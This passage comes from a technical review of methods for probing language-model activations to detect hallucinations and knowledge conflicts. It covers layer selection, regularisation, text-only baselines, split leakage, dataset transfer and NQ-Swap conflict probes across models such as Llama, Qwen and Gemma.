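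The effect can be much larger in small or uneven datasets. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of brain recordings and compared the highest test score with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. The gap averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. Part of the gap comes from picking a worse layer, and part from luck in the highest score. The comparison between the peak layer and the output layer changed direction in 9 of 36 cases. One of their test sets contained recordings from only four people, so the size of the gap may not apply to language models. A claim that middle layers beat the last one still needs the same check.

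With thousands of labelled answers, the bias in a hallucination probe is probably around 0.01 or less. That is too small to produce an apparent signal where none exists, but it is larger than the new rule's advantage over validation loss on questions.

### Using several layers

Another option is to combine several layers. Lee and colleagues' LayerMix method scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, trains a separate logistic regression at each of the five best, and averages the resulting probabilities. The five layers are usually adjacent. In Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, they were layers 17 to 21.

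LayerMix averaged 0.954 over three models and three datasets, against 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.941 for the middle layer. It equalled or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 model-dataset combinations, across 25 models. Averaging all the layers gave 0.944. Using three, seven or ten layers instead of five changed the result by at most 0.002.

Using several layers brings only a tiny gain over the best single layer, and all these results come from ready-made texts. The main benefit is that the result no longer depends on whether layer 17 or layer 18 happened to score best. Five layers make up 18% of a 28-layer model but only 6% of an 80-layer one, which could affect comparisons between models. However, the flat results for three to ten layers suggest that this matters little.

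*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAP, a probe that learns how to combine the layers. CLAP compresses the activation at each layer to 128 numbers and treats the results as a sequence. A small transformer with one or two layers then attends to the whole sequence and produces a score, so the weight on each layer can differ between answers.

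On the models' own answers, CLAP beat a linear probe on the last layer in all five models, by 0.001 to 0.025. The last layer is a weak baseline, so a probe on the single layer that did best on validation data is a more useful comparison. Suresh and colleagues made this comparison on datasets the probes had not trained on. CLAP was ahead by 1.3% to 3.6% in four models and behind by 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most recent of the five. On Llama-7B, a simpler probe that compressed the layers and joined them end to end, without attention, slightly outperformed CLAP on familiar data, scoring 0.827 against 0.820 on TriviaQA.

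Lee and colleagues also trained CLAP on their own data, where it averaged 0.928, below even the fixed middle layer. The comparison somewhat disadvantages CLAP, because its designers meant it for answers the model had generated, and because it trained on two-thirds of the data in each round while LayerMix trained on four-fifths. Still, there is little evidence so far that attention across layers justifies adding more than a million parameters.

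Bayesian search picks a single layer without trying every candidate. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) tried three random layers and fitted a statistical model to the results to predict the score at each untried layer, with a margin of uncertainty. They tried the layer with the largest expected improvement, updated the predictions, and repeated this for five steps. The search selected layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B.

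Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so "layer 29" is either a mistake or the last layer under an unusual way of counting. Liang and Wang call layer 22 a global optimum, but their eight tries can't cover all 32 layers, and they don't compare the result with a full sweep.

A Bayesian search like this makes sense when testing each layer takes a long time. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes add trainable vectors to the model's input, and training one on Qwen3-8B took about 85 minutes, so a sweep of all 36 layers would take roughly 51 hours. Lee and colleagues could score every layer with an ordinary linear probe in about 30 seconds, which leaves no time worth saving. Bayesian search also doesn't remove selection bias, because it still keeps the best of several noisy scores.

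### One procedure for every model

For a comparison between models, the procedure matters more than the particular layer. A researcher could apply the following steps to every model without changes:

1. Fix the token position and the list of candidate layers before looking at any scores. Use the same number of candidates in each model, for example 12, evenly spaced from the first block to the last.
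2. Use the same number of hallucinations and correct answers for each model.
3. Keep all answers to one question, and all questions about one document, in the same part of the data. In *Confidently Wrong*, splitting up questions about the same document raised AUROC by up to 0.03.
4. Choose the layer by nested cross-validation, using AUROC. If two layers tie, take the earlier one, as Bajwa and Poesio do.
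5. On the same held-out answers, also score the last layer and one fixed depth, such as two-thirds.
6. Report the nested score as the main result, along with the layer chosen in each round and the full curve.

In a deep model such as Qwen3-32B, twelve candidate layers would be nearly six layers apart and could miss a narrow peak in probe performance. Adding candidates for that model alone would give it more chances to get a high score by luck, so it is better to add them for every model, or to use nested selection and accept a small difference in the number of candidates.

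The fixed-depth score helps interpret a gap between two models. If one model leads by 0.03 both at the chosen layers and at the fixed depth, the choice of layer is unlikely to be the cause. If it leads only at the fixed depth, that depth probably suits it better. In either case, someone choosing a model to deploy should go by the nested score.

Comparing the peak layers of two models is not enough to show that one model's signal lies deeper than the other's. If the five rounds of nested selection pick layers 12 to 14 in one model and layers 18 to 20 in the other, the difference is probably not due to a single layer scoring well by chance. But the rounds share most of their training data, so their agreement overstates the certainty of the result. Repeating the sweep on a second dataset is a stronger test, because the best layer can depend on the dataset. In the Qwen3 models, the median best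 layer moved by 12 layers between trivia and medical questions.

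## Fitting the probe and ruling out simpler explanations

After choosing the layer, a researcher can fit a linear probe in seconds, but finding out what it has learned takes longer. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, its activations will reflect the length, and a probe can score well without detecting anything about truth. Wording, topic, and questions that appear in both the training and test data can also reveal the label. These shortcuts work in every model, because every model processes the words, so probes that score 0.9 on Llama, Mistral and Qwen may all rely on the same property of the dataset.

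### Probe capacity

A linear probe has 4,097 parameters on Llama-3.1-8B and 769 on GPT-2 Small. A linear probe can almost always fit even random labels perfectly if the number of training answers is less than about twice its number of parameters. With 3,000 training answers, the probe on Llama could therefore memorise every label, while the one on GPT-2 Small couldn't. We can tell whether a probe has learned anything only by testing it on held-out answers. Using a wider model can raise or lower the held-out score, because the probe gets more information but also has more room to overfit.

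Regularisation limits overfitting by penalising large weights. The usual version of logistic regression minimises

average log-loss + (λ/2) · |w|²

where the log-loss is high if the probe gives the correct label a low probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Using the same λ for every model looks fair but isn't. Suppose model B's activations are ten times as large as model A's and otherwise identical. B's probe can make the same predictions with weights one-tenth the size, so it pays a hundredth of the penalty. The remedy is to rescale each entry of the activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using the training answers only, and then to choose λ for each model by cross-validation from the same list of values.

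Rescaling activations doesn't remove the difference in width between models. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) removes it by compressing both models' activations to the same size. The method summarises nine layers over all the tokens of an answer and keeps the combinations of layers and entries that vary most. Every answer becomes 896 numbers, whether it comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a width of 3,584, or from the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B, with a width of 4,096. The compression uses no labels, so it can't overfit them. With the full training data, ordinary principal component analysis at the same size scored within 0.008 AUROC of this method.

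Equal size is not perfectly fair either, because 896 numbers may preserve more of one model's variation than of another's. Reporting scores both with and without compression is safest. It also helps to probe a copy of each model that has random weights. Garg points out that probes on untrained networks can be surprisingly accurate. Any score on such a copy comes from the text, the tokenizer and the width rather than from anything the model learned.

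Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network (an MLP probe) adds capacity but seems to make little difference on ordinary activations. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable*, discussed below, the two probes scored within 0.01 of each other in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The probe's capacity matters much more when the input is unusual. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each layer to a single number, which measures how far the layer's update to the residual stream departs from what its attention pattern would suggest. On Gemma-2-9B and TriviaQA, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.641 on these numbers, and one with four hidden layers scored 0.800, a larger difference than most of those between models. The input doesn't grow with the model's width, and the scores hardly changed with model size. Averaged over four datasets, they were 0.781 for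 Qwen2.5-3B, 0.777 for the 7B model and 0.781 for the 14B model. Wider activations may therefore explain part of the improvement with model size in other studies, though reducing a layer to one number could also discard whatever larger models add.

A linear probe is the better default for comparing models. If an MLP probe outperforms it on only one model, that model may encode the signal in a more complicated way, but this doesn't mean the model stores more knowledge.

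### Floors

A floor is the score of a classifier that sees the text and no activations. Garg computes it in four steps:

1. Count the short runs of words (one or two) and of characters (two to four) in each text.
2. Train several classifiers on these counts, linear and nonlinear, with the same training data and labels as the probe.
3. Choose the best one on a held-out part of the training data.
4. Score it once on the probe's test data.

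The probe's result then becomes a share of the room above the floor:

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

A probe at 0.97 over a floor of 0.49 gets 0.94. The same probe over a floor of 0.96 would get 0.25.

Garg applied this to truth directions that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had published for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. Their datasets contain short true and false statements about cities, translations and numbers. Scores are accuracies, and chance is 0.50. The floor was near chance for most datasets, such as 0.46 for cities, but it was 0.97 to 0.99 for number comparisons. A statement that begins "Ninety-one is larger than" is usually true whatever follows, so a probe can score 0.99 on such statements without relying on arithmetic.

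Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because many cues don't carry over.

| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
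| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes scored clearly above the floor on both sets of translations in both models. This is strong evidence that wording alone doesn't explain the truth directions.

In the last two rows the floor is below chance because the cues reverse. A large first number makes "larger than" likely to be true and "smaller than" likely to be false. The negated cities are the same city-country pairs with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised a pair gets it wrong. Beating such a low floor is weak evidence, so the probe also has to beat 0.50. On negated cities, the Llama-2-13B probe does so, but the Llama-2-70B probe does no better than the floor. On "smaller than", the 13B probe is wrong 93% of the time, which suggests it learned almost the same misleading cue as the word-count classifier. The 70B probe is barely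 above chance.

Truth directions generalised better in the smaller model on the cities test, by 0.38, but better in the larger model on the numbers test, by 0.48, so running only one test would give a conclusion that the other contradicts. The two successful transfers probably worked because the training data contained both a type of statement and its opposite, which made any cue that reverses between them useless during training.

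Models that read the same ready-made text share one floor, so subtracting it can't change their ranking. If each model writes its own answers, each needs its own floor. For example, if only one of two models hedges when it is unsure, its probe could score higher even if the two models' activations are equally informative. Garg's floors may also be too low, since a better text classifier might find more cues.

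### When every model scores 0.998

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, linear probes on HaluEval-QA reached an AUROC of 0.998 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.998 on Mistral-7B and 0.997 on Qwen2.5-7B. The paper used 400 question-and-answer items per dataset and kept a fifth of them for testing, which gives about 40 right and 40 wrong answers, or 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.998 means that the probe ranked about three of these pairs in the wrong order, and 0.997 means about five. With scores this close to the maximum, the test couldn't show whether one model had a much clearer signal than the others.

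The task is probably easy for reasons unrelated to the models. A GPT-style model wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, so they may differ from the right ones in length and style. Garg found a similar cue in conversations that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote to reveal a user's age, gender or social status. Word counts predicted these attributes about as well as published probes did. They became less accurate when Garg trained on one model's conversations and tested on the other's, so part of the cue was the style of the model that wrote them.

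The HaluEval results may have the same problem. A measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention, taken from the first block, before the model has done much processing, scored 0.941 on Llama, 0.902 on Mistral and 0.866 on Qwen. The paper's explanation is that attention concentrates on the supplied evidence when that evidence supports the answer. Answer length could also affect the measure, and a baseline using only answer length would help distinguish the two explanations.

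Detectors that compare several sampled answers scored between 0.439 and 0.529 on HaluEval, which is chance level. HaluEval presents each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, but these detectors ignore the supplied answer and sample new ones from the question. Their score measures how uncertain the model is about the question, which is the same in both cases, so they could hardly have done better than chance. Because of this mismatch, which the paper acknowledges, the result is no reason to prefer probes to sampling for a model's own answers.

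On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the right and the wrong answers, linear and MLP probes on the same models scored 0.904 to 0.925. These scores leave room for differences between models, but the test set is too small to measure them. With 80 test answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.91 is about 0.03. Averaging over three random seeds reduces it somewhat, but probably not below 0.02, and the scores span only 0.021. Each score is also the best of 29 or 33 layers. Neither dataset is therefore enough to rank the three models.

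### The same question in training and test

The study's third apparently perfect result comes from simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, on which the linear probes scored 0.998 to 1.00. The paper lists 78 facts for a dataset of 400 items, so each fact appears about five times on average. The train-test split balances right and wrong answers, but the paper doesn't mention keeping all items about a fact in the same set. Most facts in the test set were therefore probably in the training set too, and a probe could classify those items correctly by memorizing the facts.

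Sharing questions between the training and test data raises a probe's score when several answers to one question tend to have the same label, which is typical when researchers sample a model repeatedly. But if each question has one right and one wrong answer, and only the right one is in the training data, a probe that memorises the question will misclassify the wrong answer as right.

Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each model and compared two ways of dividing them into training and test sets. An answer-level split shuffles all the answers, so a probe may train on seven answers to a question and be tested on the other three. A question-level split puts all ten in the same set. They warn that the answer-level split can inflate scores, and that the released code of one competing detector, HARP, uses it. They use the question-level split for their main results.

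The probe could still be detecting how hard a question is, rather than whether an answer is wrong. For example, an easy question might have nine right answers and one wrong, and a hard question one right and nine wrong. A detector that scores every answer to the hard question 0.9 and every answer to the easy one 0.1 can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Yet its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90, if ties count as half. Within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question, and on that measure the detector gets 0.5. A probe on the last prompt token also gets 0.5, because that token comes before any answer and so every answer to a question receives the same score.

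Sharma and colleagues report both measures for their own method, LOTUS, and for two other detectors trained on activations.

| Model and detector | TruthfulQA, all answers | TruthfulQA, within question | TyDiQA-GP, all answers | TyDiQA-GP, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
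| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 0.796 | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ACT-ViT | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.794 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LOTUS | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.813 |

Every score falls by 0.06 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA, but the scores hardly change on TyDiQA-GP, and some rise. Each TyDiQA-GP question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so the questions may differ less in difficulty. The choice of measure can also change how models compare. With HARP on TruthfulQA, Llama leads Qwen by 0.020 over all answers, but the two are level within questions.

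### Topic, task and new datasets

Topic can predict whether a response contains errors when some kinds of prompt cause more errors than others. RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which people marked unsupported content, mixes question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses based on facts supplied in JSON, a structured data format. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

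They therefore compared ReDeEP, a detector that uses the model's attention and MLP blocks, with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

| Model | ReDeEP | Rule based on the task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7325 | 0.7119 | 0.0206 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.8181 | 0.8086 | 0.0095 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7522 | 0.7281 | 0.0241 |

ReDeEP seems to work much better on Llama-2-13B than on the other two models, but so does the rule based on the task alone. The 13B model hallucinated in 95% of its descriptions and much less often on other tasks, so the task predicts hallucination better for this model. ReDeEP's margin over the rule is smallest on the 13B model. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.395 to 0.636 on Llama-2-7B. A linear probe on that model's last layer identified the JSON prompts perfectly, so any probe trained on the mixed data could also use the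 task to predict hallucination.

A probe that relies on such a shortcut should fail on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a short passage. The AUROC was 0.514 on Llama-2-7B, 0.504 on Llama-3-8B and 0.510 on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini. Probes trained on SQuAD reached 0.686 on Llama-2-7B and 0.700 on Llama-3-8B, so the activations contained a signal that the RAGTruth probes missed.

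These figures may exaggerate the failure. For logistic regression, the reported AUROC and recall are often the same number, which suggests that the AUROC was computed from yes-or-no predictions rather than from the probe's scores. A probe that ranked the SQuAD answers well but flagged nearly all of them would then get an AUROC of about 0.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, for which the two numbers differ, also reached only 0.552 on Llama-2-7B.

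Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they trained on one of four question-answering datasets and tested on another. Scores ranged from 0.639 to 0.782 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.566 to 0.778 on Llama-3-8B. These are the averages:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Between HaluEval, SQuAD and HotpotQA | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| From TriviaQA to the others | 0.725 | 0.662 |
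| From the others to TriviaQA | 0.664 | 0.596 |

Both papers tested Llama-3-8B, so the choice of model can't explain why only one found transfer. The inputs differ, since Zhang and colleagues use one number per layer, but this is probably not the main reason. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues also tested Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses ordinary activations. That method lost about 10% on average when the dataset changed, and Zhang and colleagues' own probe lost about 9%.

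The size of the shift is the likelier explanation, since going from RAGTruth to SQuAD changes the task, the length of the responses and the definition of a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues transferred probes only between question-answering datasets, and HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA. On both models, probes transferred best from HotpotQA to HaluEval, and on Llama the transferred probe scored higher than one trained on HaluEval itself. The model mattered more when the datasets were less similar. Qwen and Llama scored nearly the same on transfers among the three similar datasets, but Qwen scored more than 0.06 higher whenever a transfer involved TriviaQA.

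A probe can score lower on a new dataset because the best possible score is lower there. Garg showed this with small transformers trained on simulated statistics problems, for which the best possible score is known. On a new set of problems, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible value also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe captured 78% of the available room before the change and 82% after it. Nobody can calculate the best possible score for hallucinations, but the score of a probe trained on the new dataset is a rough substitute.

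### Statements a model knows nothing about

Models also differ in how many of the test statements they have learned anything about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, and also wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled this last group "neither" because no model can have learned whether those statements are true.

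They trained three kinds of linear probe on the last token of true and false statements. To allow for uncertain cases, they added conformal prediction, which converts a probe's score into a set of labels meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or was empty, they counted the answer as "neither". Averaged over the 16 models, the probes did moderately well on the kind of statement they were trained on and worse on other kinds. They often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

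A linear classifier trained on all three classes at the same token did much better. sAwMIL, the method that carried over best to new topics, examines every token and fits a separate direction for each class. Its "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, although a single true-or-false probe assumes they are.

A weaker model has not learned many of the facts in an ordinary dataset, so for that model those statements are close to "neither", although they are labelled true or false. A true-or-false probe will score lower on the weaker model even if it picks up everything the model has learned, and the gap will look like a difference in how clearly the two models represent truth. Adding "neither" as a third class helps separate these cases, but a probe might recognise invented names by their spelling, so it also needs a wording floor. The results are mostly averages over the 16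 models, so they are better evidence about the probes than about which model suits them best.

### Minimum controls for ranking models

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with naive rules and simple linear probes, and testing it on a dataset it was not trained or tuned on. A comparison between models needs a few more checks, and each should use the same procedure for every model:

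1. Split the data by question, fact or document. To test the split, give each question a random label shared by all its answers. A probe trained on these labels should score about 0.5, and a clearly higher score means that questions have leaked.
2. Fit a linear probe on rescaled activations, choose λ from the same list, and report results at full width and at one common size.
3. Compute floors from answer length alone, from the task or topic alone, and from word and character counts. If the models write their own answers, do this separately for each.
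4. Report each task separately. If there are several answers per question, also report within-question AUROC.
5. Test on at least one other dataset, using the probe's scores and not its yes-or-no predictions. Report the floor there too, along with the score of a probe trained on that dataset.
6. Leave out of the ranking any dataset on which every model is close to 1.0.

Models are best compared on the probe's score minus the highest baseline score. Resampling the questions as Sellam and colleagues do, keeping each question's answers together, gives a 95% interval for the gap between two models. If that interval includes zero, the data don't support ranking one model above the other.

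## Probing for knowledge conflict and comparing it with hallucination

A researcher can probe for knowledge conflicts instead of hallucinations by keeping the same method and changing the label. The new label is harder to get right because it depends on what the probed model has memorised. The most direct test of whether conflicts cause hallucinations, and whether one probe could detect both, showed almost no overlap, but it used only one model in each direction and changed several other things at the same time.

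### Three targets

Suppose a model answers "London" when asked which city hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics, and is then asked again with a passage that names Madrid. A probe could have three targets: whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory, which of the two the model will follow, and whether its answer is wrong.

| Passage names | Model answers | Conflict? | Source followed | False? | Unsupported by the passage? |
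|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | London | No | Could be either | No | No |
| Madrid | Madrid | Yes | Passage | Yes | No |
| Madrid | London | Yes | Memory | No | Yes |
| Madrid | Paris | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes |

All three answers to the Madrid passage have the same conflict label, but the source depends on what the model does. "Madrid" and "London" each get opposite labels under the two definitions of hallucination.

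In this example, the passage that causes the conflict is also false. If every conflicting passage in a dataset is false, following the passage always produces a false answer, and a probe for the answer's source can be mistaken for a probe for errors. Telling the two apart requires a dataset that also includes passages that correct the model's mistakes.

### How NQ-Swap creates conflicts

The standard dataset for this work is NQ-Swap, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues created in 2021 from Natural Questions. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. To create a conflict, they changed only the answer in the passage, replacing it with another name of the same type, such as one city for another. The original passage serves as the case without a conflict.

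The two versions of the passage have nearly the same length and topic, so a probe can't infer the label from either. But Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that swapping names produces only shallow contradictions. An altered passage may also contradict itself. If it says that the Madrid Games opened in a stadium in east London, a probe could detect the mismatch even in a model that never learned which city was the host.

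A bigger problem is that the altered passage conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge only if the model knew the original answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask each question without a passage first. Without this check, a model that knows fewer answers will seem to have a weaker conflict signal. Let k be the share of questions the model can answer from memory, and A the probe's AUROC on those questions. If altered passages about unknown facts produce the same scores as ordinary passages, then

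measured AUROC = 0.5 + k · (A − 0.5)

The share k varies a lot between models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) asked 31 models for facts such as capitals, book authors and company founders, with no false statement in the prompt. The pretrained-only Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters recalled 28% of them, and the one with 14 billion recalled 64%. If A were 0.95 for both models, the value measured on an unchecked dataset with these recall rates would be 0.63 for the small model and 0.79 for the large one. The conflict signal would seem to grow with model size even though it was equally clear in both. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so a false statement about an author creates no conflict for them.

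The label for the original passage can be wrong too. If a model has memorised Paris as the host, the correct passage also conflicts with its memory. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building each conflicting statement from the probed model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### The signal in Llama-3-8B

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each layer of Llama-3-8B on the activation at the last prompt token. No question appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was at chance in the first layers and peaked at about 90% near layer 14. The chance-level scores suggest that individual words don't reveal the label, since early layers contain plenty of information about words. The probes could still be detecting a mismatch like the one between Madrid and east London, because detecting it requires combining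 information from different parts of the passage.

After layer 14, probes on the attention and MLP outputs did much worse than probes on the residual stream, so the later blocks probably add little new information about the conflict. On Llama-2-7B, the probe followed the same pattern on NQ-Swap and two other conflict datasets.

*Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) reports a reproduction on Llama-3-8B that reached about 80% accuracy at layer 13. The signal's location therefore seems more dependable than the exact score.

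Zhao and colleagues trained the probe for the answer's source on only the altered passages, comparing cases where the model gave the passage's answer with cases where it gave the memorised one. This probe improved up to layer 16 on Llama-3-8B and up to about layer 17 on Llama-2-7B. They conclude that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. The order of the peaks fits that conclusion, but the peaks are only two or three layers apart, and both signals could build up together.

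### Conflict signals in other models

In the closest replication, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, the same group (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) refitted the conflict probe on Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. In both models, AUROC on NQ-Swap rose up to the middle layers and then declined. Counting Llama-3-8B, this pattern has appeared in three models from two families. Other researchers have since changed the task as well as the model, so their results show how widely conflict signals occur but don't confirm the original finding.

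Yang and colleagues studied conflicts between passages, such as two reports that give different dates for the same event. The labels don't depend on what a model has memorized, so the same labels can be used for every model. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish prompts with conflicting passages from prompts with consistent ones. For most of the six types of conflict, AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts over time and ambiguous names became detectable earliest, while misinformation and faulty reasoning became detectable in later layers. They report that the types became detectable in the same order in GPT-OSS-20B, which has a different developer and architecture.

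Despite that agreement, Llama correctly answered 19.5% of the questions with conflicts over time, while GPT-OSS-20B correctly answered 63.2%. A clear conflict signal is therefore weak evidence that a model will resolve the conflict well.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, studied three models that process images and text and write long chains of reasoning. Their probes label each token as free of conflict or as showing a conflict between image and text, image and memory, or text and memory. They distinguish conflicts in the input from "effective" conflicts, which influence the reasoning and occurred in 78% to 90% of the samples, depending on the model. For conflicts between text and memory, the type closest to NQ-Swap, linear probes scored 0.92 to 0.97 on individual tokens.

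They place the signal in the middle to late layers of all three models. That fits the two 7B models, where the signal peaked around layer 20 of 28, but for the 11B model they chose layer 39 of 40. The labels may partly explain this difference. A language model marked the conflicting passages in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting sentences that mention a contradiction. Each model also writes its own reasoning, so the labelled text differs between models.

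Bae and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of conflict can detect another, using Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The training prompts contained false statements about capitals and Olympic winners. The test prompts asked for Python code and claimed that Python had removed a function or operator the model would normally use. Accuracy was close to 50% at most layers. The main exception was the 8B model, which reached 80.65% somewhere in layers 18 to 21.

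The test set has 468 statements, half of them with conflicts, so luck in choosing the best layer can't explain the 80.65% result. But a trend across three sizes of one model family is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that a general representation of conflict emerges in larger models.

The paper describes these probes as predicting which source the model used, but its appendix counts statements with and without conflicts. The probes more plausibly predict whether there is a conflict, because the 1B model followed the prompt in every Olympic example, and a probe for its source would have had only one class to learn from. The result therefore belongs with the other evidence on detecting conflicts.

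### Predicting which source the model follows

The source label is less stable than the conflict label because it depends on the model's behaviour. In the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, the models had these answers to the altered NQ-Swap passages:

| Model | Passage's answer | Memorised answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 26% | 28% |

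A probe that classifies answers as coming from either the passage or memory leaves out roughly a third of them. These may include correct answers that are worded differently, since the comparison requires an exact match. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that came from the passage also varied with the example questions in the prompt, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points over five sets of examples.

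Fouilhé and colleagues show, without using probes, that the wording of a question can strongly affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. They gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Rewording the question changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract puts the maximum at 80. The effect of further training differed between model families. Averaged over six kinds of facts, it lowered the use of memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. The same prompts can therefore produce very different mixtures of source labels in two models, and a new prompt can reverse which model relies more on memory.

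Results on attention heads, the separate units inside an attention block, are similarly unstable. Bae and colleagues cite work by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues in which disabling "memory heads" or "context heads" changed how a model responded to conflicts. But Fouilhé and colleagues report that Gaotang Li and colleagues later found that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. This finding concerns the model's components and doesn't replicate the probe results, but it is another reason to probe the residual stream rather than single heads.

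Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, set a new task that needs no knowledge conflict. They tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B could each recall names from Wikipedia passages. They removed the names a model knew, so that it had to use its memory, and left in the names it didn't know, so that it had to use the passage. The probe then predicted which source the model was using.

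Each model got its own dataset this way, with a different mix of memory and passage examples. Llama's had about five memory examples for every three passage examples, while Qwen's was nearly balanced. Even so, a linear probe on a weighted mixture of layers scored almost the same on all three models. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) at the first generated token was 0.912 to 0.922, well above the floor of 0.65 to 0.68. The signal was again deepest in Qwen, where the heaviest weight fell on layer 21, compared with layer 19 in Mistral and 16 in Llama.

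Part of this success may come from detecting that the prompt contains a name to copy, because in the training data the answer appears in the prompt whenever the source is the passage. Brink and colleagues tested this with unrelated paragraphs that contained the right answer. The linear probe fell to 0.724 and a small neural network to 0.541, close to chance. The linear probe evidently relies partly, but not entirely, on the presence of the answer.

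They also connect the source of an answer to errors. When the answer was in the model's memory but the probe indicated that the model was using an unrelated passage, the risk of an error was up to about 70% higher. When the answer had to come from the passage but the model seemed to be using its memory, the risk was about 30% higher. Many answers from the appropriate source were still wrong. This is some evidence that a source probe can help predict errors, but not that it can replace a probe trained on errors.

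### Testing each probe on the other problem

Laraspata and colleagues tested the link between conflict and hallucination directly. They reasoned that a hallucinated answer in a prompt will conflict with what the model has learned, so a conflict probe should detect it. Conversely, a hallucination probe should respond to a passage that conflicts with the model's memory.

For the first test, they trained conflict probes on NQ-Swap at all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, with separate probes for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. They then gave the model questions with ready-made answers from three datasets:

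- Mu-SHROOM, with 2,401 hallucinated answers in 14 languages and no correct ones
- the dialogue part of HaluEval, with 10,000 hallucinated and 10,000 sound responses
- HaluBench, with 7,170 hallucinated and 7,730 sound answers from fields such as medicine and finance

AUROC stayed close to 0.5 throughout the network. Accuracy varied more and reached about 0.65 at a few early and late layers. It dropped between layers 15 and 25, roughly where the same probes were best at detecting conflicts.

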